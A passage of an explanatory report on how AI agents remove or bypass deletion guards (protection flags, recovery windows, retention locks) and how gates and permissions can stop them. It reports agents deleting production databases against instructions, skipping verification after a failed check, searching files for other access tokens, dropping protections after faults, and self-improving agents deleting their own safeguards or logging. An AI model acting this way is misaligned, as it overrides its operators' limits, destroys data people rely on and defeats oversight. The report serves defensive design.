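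Locks also make it harder to erase personal data. If a guest asks the hotel to delete a passport scan, a permanent lock can keep the file long after the legal deadline. The hotel might instead destroy the file's encryption key so that nobody can read it, which is called crypto-shredding. Google Cloud's *Delete Cloud KMS resources* describes this method, but Google doesn't allow it while a file is locked. AWS does, so the same gap that lets an agent make locked data unreadable could also help the hotel meet an erasure request. The hotel would need a separate key for each guest, because destroying a shared key would make everyone's data unreadable.

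### Which data to lock permanently

A permanent lock is most useful when the user or agent that might delete the data has administrator rights. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) makes this argument for the company's write-once backups, which it says no user, agent or account administrator can change or delete. Snowflake sells the product, but the reasoning holds for any company where the same credentials control both the backups and the original data.

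Retention locks that administrators cannot lift are best for finished copies of data that nobody could recreate, such as database backups, accounting records and logs that investigators would need after an incident. The company should be willing to pay for storage for the whole retention period, even if the copy turns out to be useless. These locks are a poor fit for live databases, temporary files and personal data that people may ask the company to erase.

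The hotel could keep its nightly exports of `bookings` in compliance mode for 30 days, in an account that its agents can't reach. At 20 GB per export, this takes 600 GB and costs €12 a month. If losing all its reservations would cost the hotel €50,000, preventing one such loss in about 350 years would cover the cost of the storage. The exports contain guests' details, and the hotel couldn't remove a guest from them for up to 30 days. If that is too long, it should use a shorter lock.

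The hotel should choose the shortest period that gives its staff time to notice a loss and restore the data, because it can lengthen the lock later but cannot shorten it.

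## How guards are removed or avoided before a deletion

No principal can remove a permanent retention lock before its end date. A principal with enough rights can remove most other guards, and a deletion can also bypass a guard that is still in place.

### Five routes to a refused deletion

A guard G(s, a) depends on both the state and the requested action, so after a refusal, a principal can either change the state until the condition is true or send a different action.

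| Route | What changes | Example with `bookings` | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the guard off | State: a setting | Somebody turns off deletion protection | A ransomware attack by people |
| Cut its duration | State: the length of a window or lock | Somebody sets the recovery window for the exports to zero, then deletes them | Product documentation only |
| Meet its condition only in form | State: the fact that the guard tests | An agent backs up the database after emptying it | Hypothetical examples |
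| Use an override option | Action: the same deletion, with an instruction to skip the check | Somebody forces the deletion | A company's incident log and a second-hand report |
| Take a path that the guard doesn't cover | Action: another command with the same effect | Somebody drops the tables through a database connection | Several reported losses |

Turning a guard off or shortening its duration counts as guard removal, and leaves a changed setting that somebody could notice before the deletion. Overriding a guard, or deleting through a path it doesn't cover, doesn't change any settings.

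There is little evidence that agents shorten the recovery window before a deletion. Google allows the window to be set to zero, which makes this possible but doesn't show that an agent has ever done it.

A condition met only in form is harder to recognise, because the principal appears to comply. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must keep a copy of a file before changing it. When the backup service fails, the agent could copy the file another way and then change it, or change the file and then copy it. Both orders produce a backup file, but only the first preserves the original contents. A guard that tests only whether a backup exists would accept either, just as it would accept the empty backups described earlier.

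The agent can also change the condition that the guard checks. In an example from *LCO* (2026), a study of safety constraints for agents, a system refuses to delete two tasks because of their dependencies. The study classifies it as unsafe to change the tasks' status to get past the protection. The agent instead stops and asks the user to remove the dependencies first.

PocketOS lost its data through an older API request that lacked the dashboard's 48-hour window. Commands run inside a database also bypass this kind of guard. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), database products differ in whether they move a dropped table to a recycle bin and whether they take a snapshot before emptying a table.

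### Has an agent turned off a cloud flag and then deleted the resource?

A few searches of the web and research preprints found no public case of this. The searches did not cover the safety reports that AI companies publish with their models.

The absence is weak evidence that it has never happened. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a collection of 487 records of events involving AI agents, notes that general incident databases don't consistently record agent-specific mechanisms, such as the credentials and tools involved. A report that "an agent deleted the database" may leave out whether the agent changed a setting first.

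The best-known losses don't fill the gap. The timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* lists deletion protection among the measures Grigorev added the day after the DataTalks.Club loss. The PocketOS agent used a request that had no recovery window to remove. Replit's agent reportedly deleted Lemkin's database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The freeze was a written instruction to the agent, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the database service refused the deletion.

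### Why an agent with no harmful aim may do it

Suppose the hotel asks an agent to delete an old database, and the service returns "deletion protection is on". The agent can't tell from this message whether someone turned the flag on because the data matter or whether it is just on by default. Either way, the task is unfinished, so an agent can treat the refusal as one more obstacle even if it doesn't want to destroy anything valuable.

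Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls a related pattern "overeager" behaviour. The agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve. In one example, adapted from the company's internal incident log, a deployment of new software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification.

This is an override of a deployment check rather than a deletion check. Anthropic doesn't report what the check had found or whether the second attempt did any damage. The example shows that an agent may respond to a failed check by skipping it, but not how often this happens.

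In another example from the log, an agent got an authentication error and began searching files for other access tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. A different token changes the agent's permissions, so it may allow actions that were previously blocked.

Anthropic separates overeager behaviour from honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource is a test one. It also lists hijacking by hostile instructions in a file or web page, and a model having goals of its own, though it says it doesn't currently see the latter in practice.

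Ma and colleagues tested how agents running on seven models respond when a safety step fails. The tasks involved changing or uploading files or querying databases, and each required a protection, such as a backup, a scan for sensitive information or an access check. The researchers made some steps fail on purpose.

| Fault | Runs that ended normally | Runs in which the agent dropped a protection after the fault |
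|---|---|---|
| In the protection step | 249 | 41 (16%) |
| At random | 247 | 9 (4%) |

In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the user's task, so someone who checked only the result would have found nothing wrong. In a further experiment, agents kept planning the unprotected operation in 68 runs, even after receiving genuine evidence that the protection was missing.

The faults were artificial, so 16% isn't an estimate of how often agents drop protections in ordinary work. The comparison with random faults is more useful because it suggests that a failure in the backup or the scan may itself lead an agent to skip a protection, without anyone telling it to. A ten-minute outage of a backup service could have this effect.

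### Error messages that name the override

The message refusing a deletion can also explain how to get past the guard, as the Git and Aurora messages described earlier do. When bored-kangaroo-88486 tried to delete a Cloud SQL database, the message named the protection setting and the value needed to proceed.

Prisma makes software for defining and changing a database's structure from code. In a post on the company's blog, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) quotes two messages from database tools that name options for running a command without asking the user and for ignoring warnings about data loss, respectively.

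Such messages appear when a warning blocks a command and nobody is at the keyboard to type "yes". The tool stops and prints instructions for running the command without the question. Agents often run commands unattended. In Madden's account, an agent's goal is for the command to report success, so it does what the error message suggests.

Madden gives the example of an agent that was asked to change one field in a database's structure and ended up dropping 87 tables. The project's configuration file pointed to the production database, and the tool didn't check this. Madden links to a report in the public issue tracker for Claude Code, but in his summary he doesn't name the database tool that ran or quote the message the agent received. Prisma was also promoting a new version of its product. The case therefore illustrates the risk only second-hand and doesn't establish that the wording of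 an error caused the loss.

Naming the override in a guard's message saves time for an engineer who is deliberately emptying a test database. Leaving it out would make an override slightly less likely, but an agent could still find the option in the manual. A better message would first give the facts that bear on the decision, such as which database the command will reach and how many rows it will destroy.

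Prisma changed its own tool in several steps:

- Older versions suggested a complete reset of the database when they met a state they couldn't manage. Version 6.5 stopped offering this.
- Version 6.15 refuses the most destructive commands when it detects an AI agent, until a person explicitly consents. According to Prisma's documentation, the agent has to explain the action, warn that the loss is irreversible and confirm whether the database is for development or production before it asks.
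- Version 8 has no reset command. If an update would destroy data, the tool refuses and lists the operations responsible. The user can then approve the listed operations.

The last change narrows what an override covers. Suppose the hotel wants to remove an unused `fax_number` column from its guest records, but the tool is connected to the wrong database and would also drop 30 tables. An option that accepts any data loss would allow both deletions. An itemised list would show the 30 tables before anyone approves the change. This helps only if the person or agent reads the list, and an agent that approves every plan would still lose the tables.

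The check in version 6.15 works only when the tool recognises that an agent is running the command. Madden also acknowledges that no tool can stop a program that holds the database credentials from connecting directly and running any command.

### A deletion without a warning

Some commands destroy data without any warning to override. Earlier versions of Prisma plan changes using a "shadow database", a disposable copy that the tool wipes at the start of every run. Prisma usually creates this copy automatically, but some hosting companies don't allow that, so their users have to supply the address of a second database.

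According to the AI Incident Database, a developer reported that a Claude Opus 5 agent gave Prisma the address of the live database while repairing the structure of a personal project, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer had given the agent access to production, and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Madden describes a similar loss from late July 2026, which may be the same incident.

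The loss in this case came from planning a change, which ought to be harmless. The agent didn't request a deletion, so a guard on deletion commands would not have stopped it. A gate would have had to account for the tool wiping the shadow database, and compare that database's address with the production address.

### When other safeguards hide the loss of one

Removing a guard often has no visible effect, because other guards still protect the data. If `bookings` has deletion protection and a locked nightly export, the hotel can turn off deletion protection for months without losing anything. Those months without a loss then look like evidence that deletion protection was unnecessary.

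*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) measured this effect in self-improving agents, which rewrite their own "harness", the prompts and rules around a fixed model. An acceptance rule compares each rewrite with the previous version on a batch of tasks and keeps the rewrite if it does better. Such systems can remove safeguards without being asked to. The paper cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier self-improving agent, which removed the logging that its detector of false statements relied on.

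The study used two simulated settings. In one, an agent's notes contain login details that belong to somebody else. In the other, called OpsSim, the agent clears out old entries from a computer system, and its notes sometimes suggest a broad deletion that would also remove an entry still in use. The OpsSim agent starts with four written safeguards:

- stay within the scope of the request
- ask the owner before deleting
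- use administrator rights only after a permission error, and only on a specific path
- do a trial run before any broad deletion.

The researchers measured harm under all 16 combinations of safeguards in each setting. They called a combination protected if the agent caused harm in at most 5% of risky tasks. A combination's margin is the smallest number of its safeguards whose removal would make it unprotected.

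They then ran 411 improvement loops under ten acceptance rules, usually for eight rounds each. In 393 loops, they proposed deleting one safeguard per round, and the acceptance rule accepted or rejected the deletion. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the text freely.

A typical batch had 40 tasks, about four of them risky. If the harm rate after a deletion is still at most 5%, the chance of seeing any harm in four risky tasks is at most 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Where the remaining safeguards still worked, the measured rate of new harm was 1.6%, so the chance of seeing any in four risky tasks was only about 6%.

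The next table gives results from the login setting, with six loops per rule. The starting harness had a margin of 2. The last column shows how often a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, misused login details when it ran the finished harness.

| Rule for keeping a change | Loops that ended unprotected | Average margin left | Misuse by the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
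| The same, with no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| The same, with harm of at most 5% and none new in 120 extra runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| More tasks solved, and still protected after the loss of any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| The gain is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Checking 120 extra runs for harm kept every loop protected under the original model, but much of the spare protection disappeared. The loss showed when a weaker model used the same harness, because that model relied on different safeguards. With one such harness, two stronger models misused login details in at most 5% of runs, compared with 57.5% for Qwen3-30B.

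Requiring a significant gain worked well here because the safeguards barely hindered the agent, so deleting them brought no real improvement. In OpsSim, a tight limit on the number of steps made the safeguards a serious hindrance. The main model solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none, so deleting a safeguard brought a real gain. The significance rule allowed the deletion of "ask the owner" in 15 of 20 proposals made from the full set, and 7 of 12 loops with the main model lost their protection.

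Larger batches of tasks made this worse. With equally burdensome safeguards, all six loops kept their protection when the rule used 20 tasks and lost it when the rule used 40. Small improvements are easier to detect in a larger batch, including those that come from skipping a safety step.

Two remedies helped in OpsSim. Making the "ask the owner" text uneditable kept all six loops protected and reduced success on ordinary tasks by 5 percentage points. Requiring the agent to remain protected after losing any one safeguard also worked, but reduced success by 35 points. Neither remedy prevents every form of weakening. When a language model rewrote the harness freely, it rarely deleted a safeguard but often relaxed the check inside it.

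These safeguards were sentences in a prompt, so the percentages don't carry over to cloud flags or backups. The researchers planted most of the deletions, and 7 of the 14 tests behind their main claims came out as predicted. The arithmetic of rare harm still applies to any set of overlapping guards. The hotel could do the same test on paper by supposing that each guard on `bookings` fails in turn and checking whether the reservations could still be recovered.

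### Attackers who remove guards deliberately

People have removed cloud guards to destroy data. Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes a criminal group's attack on a large company. The group gained full administrative rights over the company's Azure resources, copied its data and then deleted as much as it could before demanding a ransom. Microsoft doesn't report that an AI agent took part.

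The attackers had mapped the company's protections in advance, including resource locks and immutability policies, which are Azure's retention locks for files. They started the mass deletion anyway, and those guards blocked some of the requests. They then removed several locks and policies and continued deleting.

Some immutability policies prevented deletion. Microsoft doesn't say why, but they may have been locked policies, which an administrator can't remove. The attackers tried to make the remaining data unreadable by encrypting it and deleting the key. Azure's soft delete covers such keys, so the company could recover it.

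The guards slowed the attackers and produced failed requests that defenders could notice. But the attackers' account could remove the lock, so the lock didn't save the data. The sequence of events also looked routine, since an engineer retiring a protected database might try to delete it, fail, change the setting and try again.

### Ordinary reasons to remove a guard

In most software systems, somebody eventually has to delete a protected resource. The table lists four common reasons, each with an invented example from the hotel.

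| Reason | Example | What should already be true |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | `bookings` has outgrown its database, and staff have set up a larger one | The new database holds all the reservations, and the website uses it |
| Migration | The hotel moves its systems to another provider | Staff have restored and checked the data there, and nothing still uses the old copy |
| Decommissioning | The hotel closes its restaurant and retires the table-booking system | The manager has agreed, and any records the hotel must keep are in an archive |
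| Test teardown | A script deletes a database that it created an hour ago | The database contains only invented data |

If a resource has a deletion protection flag on, an operator or script has to turn it off before deleting the resource. A test database may have the flag only because it shares a configuration with production, so a script that deletes the database every night may also turn off its protection every night. Operators may also shorten a recovery window to reduce storage costs or meet erasure requests.

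A destructive command in production can be routine. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes an anonymised case in which two coding agents dropped tables from production systems while debugging. Each time, the developer had created the table shortly before, for temporary use, and intended to rebuild it. A review found the deletions were authorised and harmless.

No guard blocked the agents, because the developers had turned off approval for individual commands and left production credentials where the agents could use them. With the same access, an agent could have dropped a table that nobody could rebuild, using much the same command with a different table name.

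## Whether guard removal is the step to stop

Removing a guard and deleting a resource can both be routine, so a company that gates its agents' actions has to choose which ones to send to a person. The company can check only the deletion, only the guard removal, each step separately, or the sequence as a whole.

### The two commands under each policy

The table covers two cases. In the first, an agent turns off deletion protection on the `bookings` database and sends the delete command ten seconds later. In the second, the hotel's staff turned protection off last month to retire the database, and an agent deletes it today.

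| Policy | Agent turns protection off | Agent deletes ten seconds later | Agent deletes a month after staff turned protection off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only the deletion | Runs | Waits for approval | Waits for approval |
| Check only the removal | Waits for approval | Runs if a person approved the removal | Runs |
| Check both | Waits for approval | Waits for approval | Waits for approval |
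| Judge the whole sequence | Runs, and the gate records it | Waits for approval, because the same agent has just removed the guard | Runs if the records confirm the retirement |

In the first case, every policy gives a person at least one chance to save the reservations. If the reviewer refuses the removal, protection stays on and RDS rejects the deletion anyway. If the reviewer refuses only the deletion, the database is intact but unprotected until someone turns protection back on, and a principal that doesn't go through the gate could delete it with one command.

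The reviewer also can't tell from a request to turn off protection whether or when a deletion will follow. A delete request shows exactly which database will be deleted, but reviewing it is the last chance to stop the deletion.

Cloud providers have built versions of these policies. S3's MFA delete option checks both steps. According to AWS's *Configuring MFA delete*, a request must include a code from an authentication device to permanently delete a file version or change the bucket's versioning state. Customers can't combine this option with lifecycle rules, which delete old files automatically, so it makes some routine cleanup harder.

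Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* explains how to require approval from several people before anyone removes the lien that blocks a project's deletion.

Azure checks both guard removal and deletion for backups, but treats guard removal as the more important step. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* lists two operations that customers can never exempt from a second person's authorisation: turning off soft delete or other security features, and turning off the authorisation requirement itself. Deleting all of an item's backups also needs authorisation by default, but customers can exempt it. Microsoft doesn't allow exemptions for the first two because an attacker could then remove the check and carry out the other destructive operations.

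Some coding agents have a similar rule in their instructions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces a prompt that requires confirmation before the agent deletes files, drops tables, or changes shared infrastructure or permissions. Unlike the cloud checks, this rule works only if the model follows it.

### A working definition

A gate needs some way to pick out the few changes that matter from all the others. The definition below is a working proposal, not an established standard. It uses two numbers for each state s:

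- n(s) is the fewest principals who can together cause irrecoverable loss.
- t(s) is the shortest time in which a group of that size can do it.

An action deserves the same scrutiny as a deletion if it lowers n(s) or t(s) below what the owner would accept. These differ from the n and t used earlier for the time people need to notice and undo a deletion.

Both numbers account for any preparatory commands. If one principal can turn off protection and then delete `bookings`, n(s) is 1 even while protection is on. t(s) runs until nobody can recover the data, so it includes any recovery window.

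The next table applies the definition to five changes. Where it mentions two principals, neither has the other's permissions.

| Change | Starting position | n(s) and t(s) before | n(s) and t(s) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone turns off an ordinary flag | The agent can change the flag and delete `bookings`, which has no copy | 1, seconds | 1, seconds |
| Someone turns off a flag with its own permission | The agent can delete `bookings`, but only the manager can change the flag | 2, minutes | 1, seconds |
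| Someone cuts a recovery window from seven days to zero | The agent can delete files, but only the manager can change the window | 1, seven days | 1, seconds |
| Someone deletes the last backup | The agent can delete `bookings`, but only the backup administrator can delete the copy | 2, minutes | 1, seconds |
| Someone gives the agent a new permission | The same, and the agent receives the right to delete backups | 2, minutes | 1, seconds |

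If the hotel requires two principals for `bookings` and at least two days for its files, the last four changes deserve scrutiny. The new permission is one of them, even though every guard is still on and all the data are intact. Deleting the backup deserves scrutiny only because it was the last one. If a third person held another independent copy, the deletion would lower n(s) from 3 to 2, which the hotel accepts.

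In the first row, turning off an ordinary RDS flag hardly changes either number, because the agent could already have turned it off and deleted the database within seconds. If the hotel doesn't accept n(s) = 1, the problem began when it gave one principal permission to do both.

A gate can fix this, and its position determines which step lowers n(s). If turning off protection needs a person's approval but deletion doesn't, turning off protection lowers n(s) from 2 to 1. If deletion needs approval, turning off protection leaves n(s) at 2.

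However, n(s) and t(s) measure what principals can do, not how likely they are to make a mistake. A flag that any editor can turn off still stops a script aimed at the wrong database. An owner who worries mainly about accidents could also count how many commands it would take to cause a loss from the present state. Turning off the flag reduces that count from two to one.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures the "minimum required participation" for an outcome, which is close to n(s). It applies this measure to 599 possible outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, in 13 configurations of three coding agents.

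In OpenAI's Codex, two approval-based settings allow 597 of the 599 outcomes, and 279 of those need both the agent and a reviewer, who may be a person or another AI model. The "Full Access" setting allows all 599, and the agent can bring about each one alone. Switching to it adds only two outcomes, so a gate that checks only for new abilities would rate the change as minor. Measured by n(s), the change is large because 279 outcomes no longer need a second participant.

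Chen and colleagues also distinguish adding a required participant from adding an alternative one. If the hotel gives a second agent the same right to delete `bookings`, n(s) stays at 1, although two agents could now make the mistake. Their measure covers every state that a configuration allows and doesn't include time, whereas n(s) describes one moment.

### The "no unilateral disablement" condition

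Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, set four conditions for a check on an action to be independent of the people and systems it restrains. The group under examination must not be able, by itself, to change the check's rules, supply everything it needs to approve the action, or disable it. There must also be no route to the action that avoids the check, whoever uses it.

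The third condition is "no unilateral disablement". Disabling a restriction includes removing, suspending, replacing or neutralising it, or forcing it to allow an action. The disablement is unilateral if the group needs no decision from anyone outside it, even if the action that follows does need an outsider. If a contractor can turn off protection on `bookings` but can't delete anything, the condition still fails, because somebody else with deletion rights could then delete it.

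For a guard to count as disabled, the guarded action must also remain possible afterward. This separates disabling a guard from denial of service. If somebody takes the whole RDS management interface offline, the protection check no longer runs, but no delete request can succeed either, so the guard has not been disabled in this sense.

Wu and colleagues require the removal and the action to be feasible one after the other from the starting state, because each step can be possible on its own even when the sequence is not. In an invented service, users can delete only unprotected databases, and only in maintenance mode. They can turn protection off only in normal mode, and entering maintenance mode always turns it back on. No sequence of commands would let them delete a database, so removing the protection would be harmless.

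Disabling a guard also differs from bypassing it. When an agent turns off deletion protection and deletes `bookings`, the delete request still passes through RDS's check, but the check no longer blocks it. When an agent drops the tables through a database connection, it bypasses the check, which still blocks everyone else's delete requests. Wu and colleagues draw the same distinction for an interlock, a safety device that can block a machine's commands. Diagnostic software that sends commands by another route bypasses the interlock. A change that makes the interlock accept every command disables it, even though the commands still pass through it.

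The distinction matters for a gate because disabling a guard leaves the resource exposed to every principal with deletion rights until somebody re-enables it. A bypass doesn't change the guard's setting, so a gate that checks only settings would miss it.

Wu and colleagues' preprint also improves on a simple count of accounts by treating principals under common control as one. If the same IT contractor can reset the passwords of both the hotel's manager and the backup administrator, the contractor could act as either of them, so n(s) is 1 rather than 2.

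The framework comes from a security company, has not been peer reviewed, and rests on worked examples rather than tests of real systems. Its results, like n(s), depend on a complete list of the powers each party holds. If the list omits a forgotten maintenance account, the true n(s) can be lower than the calculated value, but not higher.

### The case for stopping removal

Guard removals are more practical to check than deletions because they are rarer. Agents delete temporary files and test databases all day, and most of those never had a guard. A reviewer can look into each request when there are a few a week, but is likely to approve most of them by habit when there are dozens a day.

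The same fact leads to the most serious objection, which is that a check on guard removal can't protect a resource that never had a guard. DataTalks.Club's course platform had no deletion protection until the day after it was lost. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reviews nine reported incidents and classes two as destructive actions without consent: the loss of Replit's database, and an agent called OpenClaw deleting the emails of a safety director at Meta. The study finds that a record of approval for each destructive tool call could have exposed the violation in both cases. It doesn't mention anyone removing a guard first.

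*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary computer programs, found a similar pattern in harmless requests. When asked for a "clean" or "tidy" result, agents deleted source files and backups as clutter. This pattern accounts for 100 (22.9%) of the altered requests the study classified.

A company can answer this objection only by making sure important data have guards. Where it can't do that, it has to check the deletions themselves. The quality of the company's list of protected resources therefore limits how well a removal check works.

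Another argument is that removing a guard shows intent early. A principal rarely turns off deletion protection for its own sake, so the request suggests that an operation the guard would have blocked is about to follow. Microsoft's *Soft delete for Azure Backup* describes turning off soft delete as potentially destructive and recommends an alert for it.

But removing a guard is often legitimate, as with the replacements and test teardowns described earlier, and sometimes it has nothing to do with deletion. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* also describes agents that turned off backup and automatic recovery to keep dialog boxes from interrupting their work. A reviewer who looked for malice would find none and might approve the change.

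The reviewer can judge the step by what could happen after it, without guessing at the agent's motives. Turning off automatic recovery leaves the user's document equally exposed whether the agent does it to avoid a dialog box or to destroy the document. If the agent gives a good reason, the reviewer can still suggest a safer way to get the same result, such as turning recovery off only for a disposable copy.

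The third argument is that once the guard is gone, one ordinary command may be enough to destroy what it protected. That command could come from the same agent, from a script that the guard has blocked every night, or from a colleague who assumes the protection is still on.

However, most guard removals are reversible. Turning protection back on returns `bookings` exactly to its earlier state, so turning it off appears to meet Waghmare and Sufi's three requirements for exact restoration. For restorable actions, they suggest letting the agent act and then notifying someone. But they classify each call by its own effects, so a call that destroys nothing can get a low rating even if it makes the next call dangerous.

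But a notification, like the alerts described earlier, helps only if staff turn the guard back on before the deletion request arrives.

Removing some guards also destroys data directly. Microsoft lists shortening the retention period in an Azure Backup policy as a change that can delete existing recovery points. Soft delete can keep these points recoverable for a while, but if somebody has already turned it off, the loss may be permanent. A gate should treat such a change as a deletion from the start.

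A different problem can arise when the removal precedes the deletion by months. Suppose the manager approves turning off protection in March for a move to another provider. The hotel cancels the move, nobody turns protection back on, and in June an agent deletes `bookings` by mistake. A gate that checks only removals doesn't stop the deletion, because protection has been off since the approved removal in March.

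One answer is to stop an old approval from covering a new situation. *LEANGUARD* ties each user confirmation to the exact proposed action and a specific version of the system's state, and accepts it only once. It also takes its facts from the system rather than from the agent. A gate built this way would need to check the deletion as well as the guard removal. It would then detect in June that protection is off, whoever turned it off, and would not accept March's approval as permission to delete.

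### A month with 1,000 deletions

In this invented example, a company's agents delete 1,000 resources in a month. Twelve of the deletions follow the removal of a guard, and the other 988 resources never had one. Every removal leads to one deletion.

| Policy | Reviews | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Check every deletion | 1,000 | Losses without a recognised delete command, such as an expired backup |
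| Check only removals | 12 | The 988 other deletions, and any deletion that follows an approval given for another purpose |
| Check removals and the deletions that follow them | 24 | The 988 other deletions |
| Check every removal and every deletion | 1,012 | Losses that involve neither |
| Judge the whole sequence | Depends on the rule | Steps that the gate did not record or connect |

Reviewing every deletion would mean checking about 45 requests per working day. If each review costs €5, reviewing only the 988 unguarded deletions would cost €4,940. Whether the reviews are worth that depends on what those deletions could destroy.

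Suppose first that each of the 988 resources contains only temporary data worth €100, and that one deletion in 100 is a mistake. The month's mistakes cost about €1,000, which is less than the cost of reviewing everything. It is therefore better to check only guard removals, or guard removals and the deletions that follow.

Suppose one of the 988 is a production database worth €50,000 that somebody forgot to protect, and an agent deletes it by mistake. If reviewers catch 80% of such mistakes, the reviews save €40,000 on average. If habit has reduced that rate to 10%, they save €5,000 and barely pay for themselves. Whether the reviews are worth their cost can therefore depend on a single forgotten protection flag and on how attentive the reviewers are.

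A gate that evaluates the whole sequence could be more selective about what it sends for review. Suppose eight of the 12 removals come from a nightly script that deletes test databases it created an hour earlier. The gate could let those through and present each of the other four removals with its deletion as a single request. Among the 988 deletions, it could also pick out 20 that would destroy old data with no other copy. That makes 24 reviews, the same number as reviewing every removal and the deletion that follows it, but these include the deletion of the forgotten database.

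This depends on the gate having good records of who created each resource, who removed each guard and which copies exist. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) warns that individually permitted actions can add up to harm, and gives "gradual configuration weakening" as an example. It also says that checks on single actions are necessary but not sufficient, and that checks on an agent's history may depend on uncertain judgements about what counts as suspicious. A simple rule about deletions is easier to predict than checks on an agent's history.

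In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out mathematically which rules a gate can enforce when it has to decide before each irreversible action. The gate can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes certain at a specific step, which the gate can then block. "No agent may delete a database within a day of turning off its protection" meets this requirement, but "Anyone who turns off protection must eventually turn it back on" does not, because however long protection has been off, somebody could still turn it on tomorrow. Ray's own example of a rule the gate can't enforce is that a payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. To make sure protection is eventually turned back on, the hotel would need a separate mechanism, such as a timer that restores it.

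Ray's results also assume that the gate has accurate answers to the questions in its rule. It is easy to check whether protection is off, but deciding whether a table contains anything the hotel will miss takes judgement. A gate that relies on such judgements will sometimes block harmless deletions and allow harmful ones.

Sequence checks need not create many extra approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested one on recorded agent runs, and it added nine over 1,209 harmless runs compared with a rule that checked each call separately. Their check targeted data leaks, though, so the figure doesn't carry over to deletions.

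The month's counts may also change once the gate is in place. Ray shows that records from before a gate don't necessarily predict the results with it when blocking affects what an agent does next. For instance, if a reviewer refuses three agents' removals, those agents might drop the tables through a database connection instead. The company would still count 12 reviewed removals, and the three refusals would look like successes.

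Blocking guard removal would achieve little if an agent had another way to destroy the data. Chen and colleagues found a restriction with this weakness in OpenCode, a coding agent. Its "Plan" setting blocks the main agent's ordinary file-editing tool but leaves the command line open. The setting allows the same 537 outcomes as the unrestricted "Build" setting, and a single participant can still bring about each one.

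A check on deletions has similar gaps, because it needs a list of the commands that count as deletions. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* points out that requiring approval for an exact shell command doesn't establish which files the command will delete. The reviewer may approve a cleanup script without knowing that its target folder contains the only copy of some data. n(s) can also fall when a backup's retention period ends, without any request for a gate to check.

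### When removal is decisive, and when the deletion still is

The conditions follow from comparing two states against the owner's limits. The guard is on in s₀, and in s₁ it is off but the data is still intact.

If s₀ is within the limits and s₁ is not, removal is the decisive step. This is true of `bookings` when only the manager can turn off protection, an agent can delete the database once it is off, and no other copy exists. A loss takes two principals before the removal, but the agent can cause it alone afterwards. This holds only if the guard covers every route the agent could use. If the agent can also drop the tables through a database connection, n(s₀) was already 1, and the manager's control over the flag protected the hotel less than it seemed to.

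If both states are within the limits, the removal can go ahead without special scrutiny. For example, if the hotel keeps a tested, permanently locked export of `bookings` in an account the agent can't reach, turning off deletion protection risks an outage and the loss of the newest reservations, but not the loss of the whole database. If the hotel accepts that risk, neither step determines whether it can recover its data while the lock lasts.

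This reasoning has a weakness when several guards overlap. If any one of three guards would keep the database within the limits, only the third removal meets the definition. The owner can keep a margin by requiring the state to remain acceptable even if one more guard fails, a remedy that So and colleagues tested. The second removal then needs approval.

If both states are outside the limits, stopping the deletion is the last chance to prevent the loss. This applies to databases that never had a guard and to ordinary flags that the agent can turn off itself. It also applies to the hotel in June, three months after the manager approved the removal, because protection is already off when the agent starts. A check on the deletion is essential in these cases, but the owner should also fix the permissions that made the starting state unacceptable.

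Whether to check both commands also depends on the time between them. When a script always removes the guard and deletes the resource within the same second, the two steps happen equally often, so checking the removal instead of the deletion saves no reviews, and one check on the pair is enough. When the gap is long, the removal check protects the database during the gap, and the deletion check catches a plan that has changed since the removal.

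Under these conditions, the hotel's rule would depend on the data rather than on the command. The gate would check guard removals, new permissions and deletions for `bookings` and its backups, even if no guard was ever on, but would check none of these for a test database of invented guests. Production databases change in these ways only a few times a year, so the extra reviews would take little time, and the agents could continue routine cleanup without waiting for anyone.

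## Controlling who can remove a guard, and how fast

A company can enforce most decisions about guard removal through permissions. The usual rule is separation of duties, under which no single principal holds all the powers needed to cause a serious loss. An employee who enters invoices, for example, shouldn't also approve the payments. Similarly, a principal that can delete a database shouldn't also be able to lift its protection. In the notation of the previous section, this keeps n(s), the fewest principals needed to cause irrecoverable loss, at 2 or more.

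### Can a policy single out the RDS flag?

AWS access policies allow or deny named actions, optionally under conditions the customer sets. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon RDS* lists the conditions available for `ModifyDBInstance`, the action that changes a database's settings. They include the database's tags, engine and storage size, but not deletion protection. The matching action for Aurora clusters has no condition for deletion protection either.

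A policy therefore can't let an agent resize `bookings` without also letting it turn off deletion protection. The same permission lets the agent set the retention period for automated backups to zero.

Deletion is a separate action, so the hotel can still divide the two powers.

| The agent's permissions on `bookings` | Can it turn protection off? | Can it delete the database? |
|---|---|---|
| Modify and delete | Yes | Yes, after turning protection off |
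| Modify only | Yes | No |
| Delete only | No | Only while protection is off |
| Neither | No | No |

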